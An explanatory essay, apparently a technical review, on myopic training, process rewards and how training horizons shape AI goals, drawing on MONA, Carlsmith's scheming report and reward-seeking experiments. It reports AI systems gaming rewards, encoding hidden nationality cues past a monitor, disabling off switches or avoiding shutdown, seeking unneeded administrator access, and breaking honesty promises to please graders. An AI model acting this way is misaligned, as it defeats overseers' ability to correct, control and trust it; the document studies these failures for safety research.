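| V\* | Myopic | −0.41 | 0 | Prepare |
| V\* | γ = 0.9 | −0.41 | 0 | Prepare |
| −1 in P1, 0 elsewhere | Myopic | 0.30 | −1.00 | Comply |
| −1 in P1, 0 elsewhere | γ = 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.71 | Prepare |

For the far-sighted agent, the potential changes only the course of learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding the shaping reward has the same effect on a learner's updates as starting the learner with different value estimates. The myopic agent gets all its foresight from the potential, so whoever sets the potential decides what the agent will prepare for.

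### Whose foresight?

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo used an equivalence of this kind to argue against myopic training. Suppose we know the ideal reward function. The best approval for a myopic agent is then the optimal action value, and training on it favours the same policy as ordinary training on the ideal reward. The conversion also works in the other direction. If M(s, a) is the overseer's approval for an action, ordinary training favours the same policy when the reward is

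M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

For example, suppose an overseer scores disabling the off switch at −0.1, the step out of P1 at 0.9 and the step out of P2 at 1. The equivalent rewards at γ = 0.9 are −0.91, 0 and 1. The return from disabling the switch is −0.91 + 0.81 = −0.1, so a far-sighted agent also complies. Ngo concluded that myopic training has no major benefit to justify the extra work of predicting each action's consequences.

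Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, accepted the equivalence but disputed the conclusion. The equivalence holds for perfect feedback, whereas Shah's case for myopic training was about mistakes in the feedback. A small error in a reward function can make a catastrophic strategy optimal, because simple rewards tend to favour instrumental goals such as gaining resources. Approval with a small error is much less likely to do this, because the agent gains from such a strategy only if the overseer approves of the steps in it. Shah also saw no reason to convert approval into an equivalent reward, since the agent would then have to work out again which actions deserve credit.

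Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. An agent rewarded for the number of berries has reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, and so does an agent whose overseer approves of whatever seems likely to produce more berries. Shah answered that an overseer would disapprove if they saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries. Ngo doubted that approval of this kind could train a competitive agent. To judge an unfamiliar strategy, an overseer would have to predict its results and rate them, which amounts to calculating a value function by hand.

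Alexander Turner suggested that a dangerous plan would need many separate approvals. Ngo replied that the approvals aren't separate if the overseer judges every action by the same expected result.

By the end, Ngo and Shah broadly agreed that their disagreement depended on whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they often can, since people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb, and reject some actions without calculating the results. Shah conceded that an overseer training an agent more intelligent than itself would probably have to focus on consequences, but hoped that help from other AI systems could keep overseers ahead of the agents they train.

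In the off-switch example, Ngo is right if the overseer only forecasts reward, and Shah is right if the overseer refuses to approve of disabling the switch. The protection this refusal provides is weakest where the overseer knows least about how to do the task, because the overseer then has the most reason to defer to predicted results.

Shah and Ngo also disagreed about whether the overseer could use hindsight. A myopic overseer has to rate an email as soon as the agent sends it, whereas ordinary training can give it a reward of 0 and wait for the reply. Shah first suggested that the overseer could watch the whole episode and then rate each action. Ngo pointed out that if the agent's first few actions had misled the overseer about the final state, the overseer would approve of all of them, assigning the same credit as ordinary training. *MONA* is consistent with Ngo's view on this point,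 since it requires that approval not depend on an action's observed consequences.

### What process rewards measure

Rewards for intermediate steps can come from several sources, only some of which contain a forecast. One source is human judgement. For the PRM800K dataset, people judged whether each step in solutions to mathematics problems was correct, and developers train reward models to predict such judgements. Whether a step is correct doesn't depend on how the solution ends, so this reward isn't a value estimate, although graders' expectations may influence their judgements.

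Human labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method by Wang and colleagues, instead has a language model finish a partial solution several times and records how often it reaches the right answer. This success rate estimates the expected return from the step onward, so it is a value estimate. It uses complete continuations, like a Monte Carlo return, so it needs no bootstrapping. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that labels made this way are often worse than human ones.

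*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) rewards each step by how much it changes the success rate, which is a difference between two value estimates. The model that finishes the solutions, called the prover, can differ from the model in training.

In the sales report example, 60% of attempts with administrator access pass, compared with 20% of those without it and 30% of all attempts. Suppose training adjusts turn 3 using only that turn's reward, and a human judge considers the access unnecessary.

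| Source of the reward | Ask for access | Carry on without it | Contains a forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement of the step | 0 | 1 | No |
| Success rate of continuations | 0.6 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Change in success rate | +0.3 | −0.1 | Yes |

With either automatic method, myopic training makes the request more likely. When the reward is the change in success rate, the request gets the same average credit, +0.3, as it did under GRPO with the full return. Myopic training on process rewards therefore doesn't by itself remove instrumental pressure. *MONA* explicitly rules out Math-Shepherd's method as a source of approval.

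The size of the pressure depends on the prover. Setlur and colleagues often use a prover that gets K attempts and keeps the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. With four attempts, the prover's success rate is 97% with access and 59% without. With 32 attempts, it is above 99.9% either way, so requesting access earns almost no reward.

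Such a prover also gives a poor training signal, because it hardly distinguishes good steps from bad ones. A very weak prover has the same problem, since it fails whatever the step. Using the model being trained as its own prover adds nothing to ordinary outcome training, which already credits steps by their advantage. Provers between these extremes of strength worked well. With models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, Setlur and colleagues combined progress rewards with the final score and got accuracy more than 7% higher than with the final score alone, using about a sixth as much training data.

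This training isn't myopic, because the final score still trains every step. But each progress reward trains only its own step. If training also summed the progress rewards, their intermediate terms would cancel, as they do with a shaping reward. The sum from any step onward would be the final result minus the prover's success rate before that step, which is the outcome reward again with a different baseline.

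Subtracting the earlier success rate mattered a lot in practice, although it shouldn't matter to a learner that can compare every possible step from the same state. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the success rate itself, the model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". If a strong prover solves a problem 90% of the time, restating the problem earns about 0.9 under this scheme, although it achieves nothing. The model could have earned more by solving the problem, but it got stuck on this easy reward. With the earlier success rate subtracted, restating the problem earns about 0.

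### Adding up the scores

Rewards based on human labels of each step can avoid forecasting later success, but ordinary training still sums them across steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on PRM800K's human step labels and used it to train models on mathematics problems. With the usual sum of rewards, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to around 30%.

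The reward model gave high scores to steps in which the model described its approach and low scores to mistakes in the solution, so the model learned to describe approaches without solving anything. Summing the step scores makes this worse because the total grows with the number of steps. Ten opening remarks that score 0.5 each total 5, while a correct solution with three steps that score 0.6 each totals 1.8.

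Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, which makes the solution worth more than the ten remarks, 0.6 against 0.5. If the second step of the solution is wrong and scores −0.8, the first two steps each get a return of −0.8 and the third gets 0, because it didn't contribute to the mistake. To implement this, they weight the rewards so that the lowest one dominates, then add them up as usual.

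| Training, 7-billion-parameter model | What happened | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Step rewards, summed | Collapsed at step 25 | Around 30% at step 80 |
| Step rewards, minimum | Reward hacking at step 270 | 49.3% |
| Minimum, plus known answers for a tenth of the problems | Training stayed stable | 53.3% |
| Final answers only | Training stayed stable | 48.3% |

The scores in the last three rows come from the best saved version of each model, so taking the minimum delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. The later hack was to write only a pleasantry, such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday". The reward model reads a solution from left to right, so it gave the pleasantry a high score without accounting for the missing solution. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems was enough to discourage this.

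Using the minimum of the per-step rewards instead of their sum limits how much reward an agent can accumulate, but it doesn't shorten the horizon. An early step still gets credit for its effect on the lowest later score. If administrator access raises the lowest score in the rest of a task from 0.1 to 0.4, and the request for access scores 0.5, the return from asking is 0.4 instead of 0.1. The hacks in these experiments involved no tampering or preparation. They show that summing can reward empty steps, which is a different problem from instrumental pressure.

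### From prediction to observed outcome

*MONA* ranks six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe, according to how far the approval reflects what the agent actually achieves.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What the agent could still exploit |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | The overseer's misjudgement of the step |
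| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The same, with more room for plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the predictor foresees but doesn't report as undesirable |
| Finishes the task and uses the reward obtained | Hacks that the overseer completes without noticing |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and judges the results | Any hack that works in the simulator |
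| Lets the agent finish in reality and calculates the return | Everything ordinary training would reward |

The researchers expect the second method to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. The first is safer but more restrictive, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have made or carried out. The last method, at the other end of the range, is ordinary reinforcement learning.

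Math-Shepherd is close to the fifth method. In a math problem, only more text follows a step, so sampling continuations simulates the rest of the task perfectly. When Setlur and colleagues use a separate prover, their method is closer to the fourth, with another model in place of the overseer.

*MONA* tests a version of the fourth method on the loan task. The model rewrites an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then reads only the rewritten text and accepts or rejects the application. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicts the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

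Ordinary training taught the model to convey an applicant's nationality through its tone. One applicant was a Welsh teacher whose income exceeded her expenses by $355 a year, and the model described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the model presented the same figures as a cause for concern. The model didn't learn to do this when it was trained using MONA with the usual monitor-based approval for the first turn.

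The researchers then changed the approval. A frozen model, which didn't learn during the experiment, read the rewritten application and made the decision, and the researchers used the reward for that decision as the approval for the rewriting. The hack came back as the agent quickly learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions followed that tone.

Training was still myopic, so the agent had no incentive to cooperate with its own later self. It could instead cooperate with the frozen model, which did not need to have learned a code, because a sceptical summary makes most readers more sceptical. The approval was in effect a value estimate from a single continuation. This is direct evidence that such an estimate can restore a two-step hack without bootstrapping or a long optimisation horizon. However, the task has only two turns, and the researchers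 designed it so that the hack would increase reward.

### Learned approval

Overseers can't rate every step of a large training run by hand, so a practical version of MONA would probably need a model that predicts approval. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, from March 2026, Nathan Heath tried this in the grid world where an agent can block a camera and score twice. Heath trained two simple classifiers on recorded episodes. Given the time, state and action, one predicted the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of the hack. The predicted approval was the first probability minus the second.

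In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the original ideal approval. Heath suspects the agent had not trained for long enough. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run each. An agent this unskilled has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Longer training could improve the agent's performance, bring the hack back, or both.

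The design also loses part of MONA's appeal, because the second classifier needs examples labelled as hacks, whereas MONA should work even when nobody can recognise the hack. A program can label hacks automatically in a grid world, but for a new kind of task, the classifier could learn only from hacks that someone had already found. Both classifiers also predict how an episode will end, so their approval is more like a value estimate than a judgement of the step.

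### When value is mistaken for reward

A value makes a good reward for a myopic agent because it already includes expected future rewards. If training adds up these values over many steps, it counts the same future rewards repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how bad the result can be.

The agent starts in a common state, where the reward is 0. If it picks "move", it reaches an instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise remains where it is. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. From there, "move" leads to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M. The agent then returns to the common state. It can also pick "stay" in the common state or at the instrumental goal.

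Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. An agent that always moves spends on average 100 steps in the common state and one at each goal. It earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst possible average is −1, which an agent gets by staying at the instrumental goal.

If we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 18.63 and the terminal goal 19.81. Each value is how much better it is for an optimal agent to start in that state than in the common state. The instrumental goal has a high value despite its negative reward because the terminal goal is one step away.

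Now suppose the designers' reward function mixes reward and value:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV\*

Marklund and colleagues call this conflation, and β (beta) is its degree. The agent maximises its average reward under r̂.

| Degree of conflation β | r̂ at the instrumental goal | Average r̂ from always moving | Agent's choice at the instrumental goal | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.19 | Move | 0.19 |
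| 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.20 | Move | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.21 | Stay | −1 |
| 1 | 18.63 | 0.38 | Stay | −1 |

The switch happens at a β of about 0.06. Above that, the agent does as badly as possible by the true reward. It stays one step from the terminal goal because reaching it would mean going back to the common state for a long time. The first theorem generalises this by showing that the agent ends up with an average of −1 for any degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

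Even at β = 1, a myopic agent that judges each action by the value of the next state moves on from the instrumental goal, because moving on leads to a state with value 19.81 and staying leads to one with value 18.63. If the same values are used as rewards, an agent that maximizes discounted return prefers to stay once γ exceeds about 0.06. A signal that is safe with a one-step horizon can therefore fail when the training horizon is only slightly longer.

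Subtracting the value of the state the agent leaves, as in potential-based shaping, prevents the failure. Staying at the instrumental goal then earns −1 + 18.63 − 18.63 = −1 on each step, and always moving averages 0.19 again. The subtraction made no difference to the myopic agent in the off-switch example, but here it keeps the far-sighted agent from collecting the same value repeatedly. In an older experiment with a simulated bicycle, the agent earned rewards for getting closer to its destination but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the destination. An equal penalty for moving away would have cancelled the reward from each circle.

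The correction has to be accurate, though. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues that used the optimal advantage, which includes this subtraction, as a reward. The exact advantage preserves the best policy, but agents trained on learned approximations did poorly.

### How value gets into a learned reward

Designers can conflate reward and value by deliberately rewarding progress, but it can also happen by accident when they learn a reward function from people's choices. The usual method shows people two short clips of behaviour and assumes that they prefer the one with more reward in it. Marklund and colleagues consider a person who also takes into account where each clip ends. The person compares

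r₀ + r₁ + … + V\*(final state)

This has the same form as an n-step bootstrapped target, with the person's expectations in place of a critic. Someone who sees one clip end at the instrumental goal and another end in the common state prefers the first because it ends closer to success. The method then assigns reward to the instrumental goal itself.

The second theorem covers clips that are one transition long and begin in the same state. With unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals V\* plus a constant, so β is 1. In the three-state example with ε = 1/100, an agent trained on this reward gets the worst possible average whenever M is more than about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

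In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues had already seen the behavior this result describes when they trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the learned reward was high where success seemed near. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

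Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and some high-value, low-reward state is easy to revisit. Their first theorem covers only the three-state example, and they acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their definition of conflation exactly. They report no experiments of their own with trained agents. The Atari cases support the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs in language models.

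Single-response training gives the long horizon little opportunity to return, because each episode ends with one score. The risk arises if developers score every turn of a long task in a way that reflects people's expectations, then train on the sum. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its learned reward function assigns value to short periods in which a patient resists a compulsion, since these are steps towards recovery. The therapist could keep arranging short periods and never build up to longer ones, because a cured patient leaves and brings no further reward.

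The same mechanism could make an agent avoid shutdown even when its overseers want it to shut down. If a learned reward function gives reward for steps towards shutting down, such as saving files and closing programs, an agent trained on the sum of these rewards can get more reward by repeating the steps than by completing the shutdown. The reward function would then in effect reward staying on, so the agent would have a reason to avoid shutdown without any further goal.

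## Can an agent trained without returns still act for later gain?

Several common training methods never compute a return, and some don't use rewards either. They can still produce an agent that prepares for later gain, because the foresight can come from the training examples or from a selection process outside the training. The model may also have long-term goals from an earlier stage of training, and training on one step at a time doesn't necessarily remove them.

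### Foresight in the examples

Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations trains a model to predict what the demonstrator did next. The update does not make an action more likely because of what follows it. But if an office worker asks for administrator access when preparing one in four sales reports, a model that copies the worker well will ask about as often. It reproduces the worker's preparations, whether they are sensible or excessive. A model that copies another model also picks up its habits. In the vulnerability games presented at ICML 2026, exploits spread from one model to others trained on its outputs.

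Developers often have a model attempt a task many times and fine-tune it only on the attempts that succeed. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at the sales report. In four of them it asks for access on turn 3, and three of those four pass the final check. All the other attempts fail. The request appears in 40% of the attempts but in all three fine-tuning examples, so fine-tuning makes it more likely, although nobody rewarded that step or estimated its value.

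The filter checks only the finished report, but it keeps or discards the whole attempt, so turn 3 stays in the data because of something that happened seven turns later. In effect, every turn gets a weight of 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, which is the undiscounted return in a task whose only reward is a final 1 or 0. So at the first update, filtered fine-tuning pushes the model in the same direction as a simple policy-gradient method with γ = 1. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a paper titled "Supervised fine tuning on curated data is reinforcement learning (and can be improved)".

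Three examples are not much evidence, and the filter can also select habits that do nothing. If access made no difference, there would be a 1 in 30 chance that all three successes were among the four attempts in which the agent asked for it. A useless habit that appears in half of the ten attempts has a 1 in 12 chance of appearing in all three successes. A model has many habits, so a few useless ones will probably pass the filter.

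With the pass rates used earlier (60% with access, 20% without), each round of the process triples the odds of asking for access, because an attempt is three times as likely to succeed with it. If the model starts by asking in 25% of attempts and matches its training data each time, it asks in 50% after one round, 75% after two and 90% after three.

Preference optimisation computes no return either, but its effect depends on how someone chose the preferred answer in each pair. If each pair consists of an attempt that passed and one that failed, the request for access appears in 50% of the preferred attempts and about 14% of the rejected ones, so training favours it. If people compare single replies without seeing what happens next, later results can affect their choices only through what they expect. OLMo-3's instrumental rate rose during preference optimisation, before reinforcement learning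 began.

With return-conditioned models, developers select for high returns when they use the model instead of during training. They train the model to imitate all the attempts, good and bad, each labelled with its return, and later prompt it for an attempt with a high return.

| Method | Attempts that ask for access |
|---|---|
| Imitate all attempts | 25% |
| Imitate successful attempts, one round | 50% |
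| Imitate successful attempts, three rounds | 90% |
| Return-conditioned, asked for a return of 1 | 50% |
| Return-conditioned, asked for a return of 0 | 14% |

To keep outcomes from influencing the data, developers would have to filter individual turns instead of whole attempts, keeping a turn if a judge found it acceptable regardless of how the attempt ended. Even then, outcomes could influence the data indirectly if the judge's approval amounted to a value estimate.

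### A game against one's past self

Later gain can influence training even when every update is myopic. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) designed a small game to test whether a learner that should ignore the future does so. In each round the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that move and its previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
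|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating but lowers the next reward by 1, so cooperating is better if training counts later rewards with γ above 1/2. At γ = 0, a learner should defect. An agent that always defects earns −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperating here stands for any sacrifice made for a later benefit, whether or not the behaviour is good, including the 0.4 that an agent gives up to disable its off switch.

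The researchers first trained a simple policy-gradient learner with γ = 0. Its policy was a single adjustable number that set the probability of defecting. As expected, the learner almost always learned to defect.

They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, each with its own copy of the game. After a fixed number of rounds, it replaces the worst-performing fifth of the learners with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts the learning rates. Each learner still trained with γ = 0, and the ranking used only the reward from the latest round. Even so, large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when selection was frequent.

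For example, suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0, and they change only through selection, which follows every round. One learner switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so selection copies its policy to a second learner. In the next round, the first defector earns −1/2 because of its own last move, while the second earns 1/2. From then on both earn −1/2, less than the three cooperators, and selection replaces them within a few rounds. A defector earns more than the cooperators only in its first round of defecting and ranks below them in every later round.

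Krueger and colleagues identify two reasons for the cooperation. First, the outer process can optimise over a longer period than the learners inside it. They tested this by replacing population-based training with an outer policy-gradient learner that maximised the total reward over the last T rounds. It produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1. The second reason is a correlation between the agent's current and previous moves, which can produce cooperation even without an outer process.

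The incentive can also arise without rewards. In a second test, a model predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so the best prediction is 0 for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable next time, and therefore easier to predict. Models trained with ordinary supervised learning didn't exploit this effect, but they often did when population-based training was added.

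### Cooperating because of a correlation

In this game the agent can't observe its previous move, so Q-learning with γ = 0 keeps one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting, each an average of the rewards received for that move. If the agent had cooperated and defected equally often beforehand, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would learn to defect.

But the agent's previous moves depend on the same estimates. The agent chose at random 10% of the time, so it made the move with the higher estimate in 95% of rounds. While it mostly cooperates, its occasional defections nearly always follow cooperation and earn 0.45 on average, compared with about −0.05 for cooperating. The estimate for defecting rises above the estimate for cooperating, and the agent switches to defecting. Now nearly every defection follows another defection and earns −0.5, so the estimate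 for defecting drops and the agent goes back to cooperating. The average for defecting includes penalties caused by earlier defections, which makes defecting look about as bad as cooperating.

In 3 of 5 runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, with both estimates close together. Of 30 runs, including those five, 10 failed in this way. Running the experiment for 50,000 rounds instead of 3,000 didn't end the cooperation.

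To produce these failures, the researchers gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection, which had earned −1/2, and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without this start, it always learned to defect. The failures also depend on hiding the agent's previous move from it. If it could observe that move, it would keep separate estimates for the two rows of the table, and defecting would be better by 1/2 in each. So the result shows that γ = 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but gives little reason to expect the failure in other settings.

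### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. The benefit of a sacrifice then goes to whichever learner arrives next. Because a cooperator now improves its competitors' scores instead of its own, selection no longer favours it.

This worked well in the small tests. None of the Q-learning agents ended up mostly cooperating, and learners with population-based training usually cooperated about as rarely as those without it. The exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

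Supervised training didn't prevent a recommender from changing its audience in a simulation of a news site with ten types of users and ten types of articles. The recommender was trained to predict clicks. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked the articles they saw became more likely to return. The recommender could therefore raise its accuracy either by predicting better or by ending up with an audience that was easier to predict. Adding population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also sped up the changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. This extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, perhaps because less accurate ones couldn't exploit the opportunity.

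Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce these changes, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. The researchers think it is unsuitable here because the copies diverge, so the best prediction for one audience may be wrong for another. Long agent tasks would have the same problem, because a coding agent moved to a different half-finished project on every turn would have trouble learning the job at all.

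### Developers as a selection loop

Developers also apply selection when they train several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. Suppose they train eight versions on the sales report task, adjusting each turn only by its own reward, and then keep the version with the highest pass rate. By chance, one version asks for access in 10% of attempts and another in 40%. With the pass rates used earlier, the first passes 24% of the time and the second 36%. A few hundred test runs would usually reveal the difference, and the developers would keep the version that asks more often. The final result would then have influenced what the model does at turn 3, even though no update used it.

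*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, distinguishes two kinds of episode. The intuitive episode is whatever unit the designers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The incentivised episode is the period over which training directly pushes a model to care about the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to July, the incentivised episode can't be longer than six months, because no update can depend on anything that happens after July. It can also be much shorter. In the sales report case, the intuitive episode for training is one turn, but choosing by pass rate extends the incentivised episode to the whole task.

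The period one might call an episode can differ from the period over which training rewards a model, even without any outer selection. Carlsmith gives the example of a language model that learns to predict the next token. One might call each prediction an episode, but training also rewards the model for computing things early that will help it predict later tokens.

Choosing among versions can favor agents that act for later gain. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, after which the designers keep whichever did best in the last game. This favors any agent that can give up reward in earlier games to improve its last one, but Carlsmith expects that such outer loops may push much more weakly than gradient updates do. Choosing one version out of eight conveys at most three bits of information, while training makes thousands of updates. The game against one's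 past self also needed large populations and frequent selection to produce cooperation reliably, which a developer comparing a handful of versions every few weeks doesn't have.

Selection across separate tasks should be weaker still. If every test starts from a fresh copy of the environment, a model can't gain from what it did in an earlier test. This no longer holds when developers judge versions by how well they do over months in a shared codebase or with the same group of users, because each version's earlier actions then affect its later results.

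### Myopic training and myopic thinking

A model trained with a short horizon can still take later consequences into account when it acts, because the horizon only limits which consequences can change the model during training. For example, a model might already ask for administrator access in a quarter of its reports, perhaps because it learned from people who did. If the request comes on turn 3 and myopic training rewards only the finished report, every choice on that turn earns 0, so training neither supports nor discourages the habit. To remove it, an overseer would have to rate the request below the alternatives.

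Myopic training discourages giving up immediate reward, so in the comply-or-prepare example, a model that prepares for the sake of a distant goal would learn to comply. But this works only if the choice comes up during training, and it may change the model's behavior in training without changing its goal.

Carlsmith describes a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It might learn the goal of maximising coins within those ten minutes or over all time. If collecting coins now never reduces the number it can collect later, both goals lead to the same behaviour and reward. Training can then leave the model with a goal that extends beyond the incentivised episode, which Carlsmith calls a beyond-episode goal.

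There are several reasons to expect such goals. A time limit is an extra condition on a goal, and a model might not learn it. Carlsmith points out that if a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem, its goal could still include someone solving it after the five minutes are up. A model may also learn a limit in units other than clock time. If an assistant learns to finish within 100 clicks, it's unclear how many hours or days that allows. Designers may also want a model to have a long-term goal. A company might train a model on short episodes by rewarding actions that seem likely to raise the company's long-run profits, and the model might then learn to pursue those profits.

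The main reason for doubt is that training doesn't directly reward caring about what happens after the episode, and penalises it whenever it reduces reward. A model that used its five minutes to write a letter urging the world to solve the maths problem within a century would get a low score. Designers can look for such cases, for instance by offering the coin collector fewer coins now in exchange for more later and training it not to accept. Carlsmith thinks this could work well on a model that doesn't yet understand that it is in training. A model that does understand might turn down the trade to protect its goal from being changed, in which case the designers would learn little from the test.

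Training might also create a beyond-episode goal because a model with such a goal would try hard to score well. Carlsmith doubts that this is easy, because gradient training proceeds by tiny changes, each of which would have to increase reward, and slightly lengthening a model's horizon might not give it any reason to care about its score. By analogy, he suggests that slightly strengthening a few connections in the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family probably wouldn't make him devoted to the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule this out, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable. Some people wrongly thought, for example, that eyes could not evolve.

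Carlsmith estimated a roughly 25% chance that a somewhat better-than-human model, trained by 2023 methods on varied long tasks, would perform well in training largely to gain power later. The estimate assumes that the model has coherent goals and understands its situation. Carlsmith also suggests that training on shorter tasks might reduce the risk. The estimate is a personal judgement about training on long tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often strictly myopic training would fail.

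Rohin Shah is more sceptical. In a June 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Shah said that developers run reinforcement learning over a week or a month at most, so by default we should expect a model that exploits flaws in its reward to get a high score within that time. Taking over the world, Shah argued, would require a goal with a much longer horizon. This seems a reasonable default for what training directly encourages, though a week is still long enough for an agent to gain access it doesn't need or interfere with a monitor. Shah's argument also leaves open what the model brings from pretraining, when it learned to imitate text by people with plans that last for years.

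### Does a trained model aim at reward?

These arguments assume that the horizon of the reward roughly indicates the horizon of a model's goals. Alexander Turner questioned that assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). His central claim is that in policy-gradient methods, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it but doesn't specify the trained agent's goals, which may have nothing to do with reward.

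In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward reinforces recognising rubbish, picking it up and dropping it in the bin. If the robot later learns that it could get reward by pressing the button, it has no obvious reason to do so, because training never reinforced thoughts about the button. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and lead to less rubbish in the bin.

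One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that always goes along with reward. If an agent gets a reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, yet most people don't make that their aim. Another objection is that some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest return. Those proofs require an agent to try every action many times, which no agent could safely do in the real world.

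If Turner is right, an agent trained on returns won't necessarily care about its return, which weakens the case that long-horizon training produces agents that seek reward for its own sake. But the argument also makes myopic training less reassuring, because if the agent's goals aren't copies of its reward, setting γ to 0 doesn't ensure that those goals extend only one step ahead. A robot that learned to put rubbish in the bin under myopic training might still fetch a bigger bin to hold more rubbish later.

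In the essay, Turner allows that a learned goal could be reward itself, because training on many different tasks could reinforce reasoning about reward. That reasoning helps on all of the tasks, while a habit like picking up rubbish helps on only one. Turner hadn't analysed what happens when a language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining. The pretraining text covers rewards, graders and AI training, so the model can reason about them from the beginning, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen that reasoning.

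### Experiments on what training leaves behind

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy of the same version on documents saying the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking its promise to a supervisor to be honest.

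| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also became more likely over the run to follow the coding style a grader supposedly preferred, rather than one preferred by users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the models' choices changed little over the run. So the models hadn't simply become more responsive to any claim in the documents.

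Højmark and colleagues put the claims in training documents because a model may treat a preference stated in its prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Some other examples resemble the choice Turner uses to define an agent that aims at reward. In one, a user asks for an odd number, metadata shows that the grader rewards even numbers, and the model gives an even number. The researchers picked these transcripts by hand, so the transcripts don't show how common the behaviour is.

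This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model act on its beliefs about the grader, which Turner's robot would have had little reason to do. But Højmark and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being changed or to gain influence later. Only the second needs a goal beyond the episode. The training run also wasn't myopic, and o3 was already an old model by 2026.

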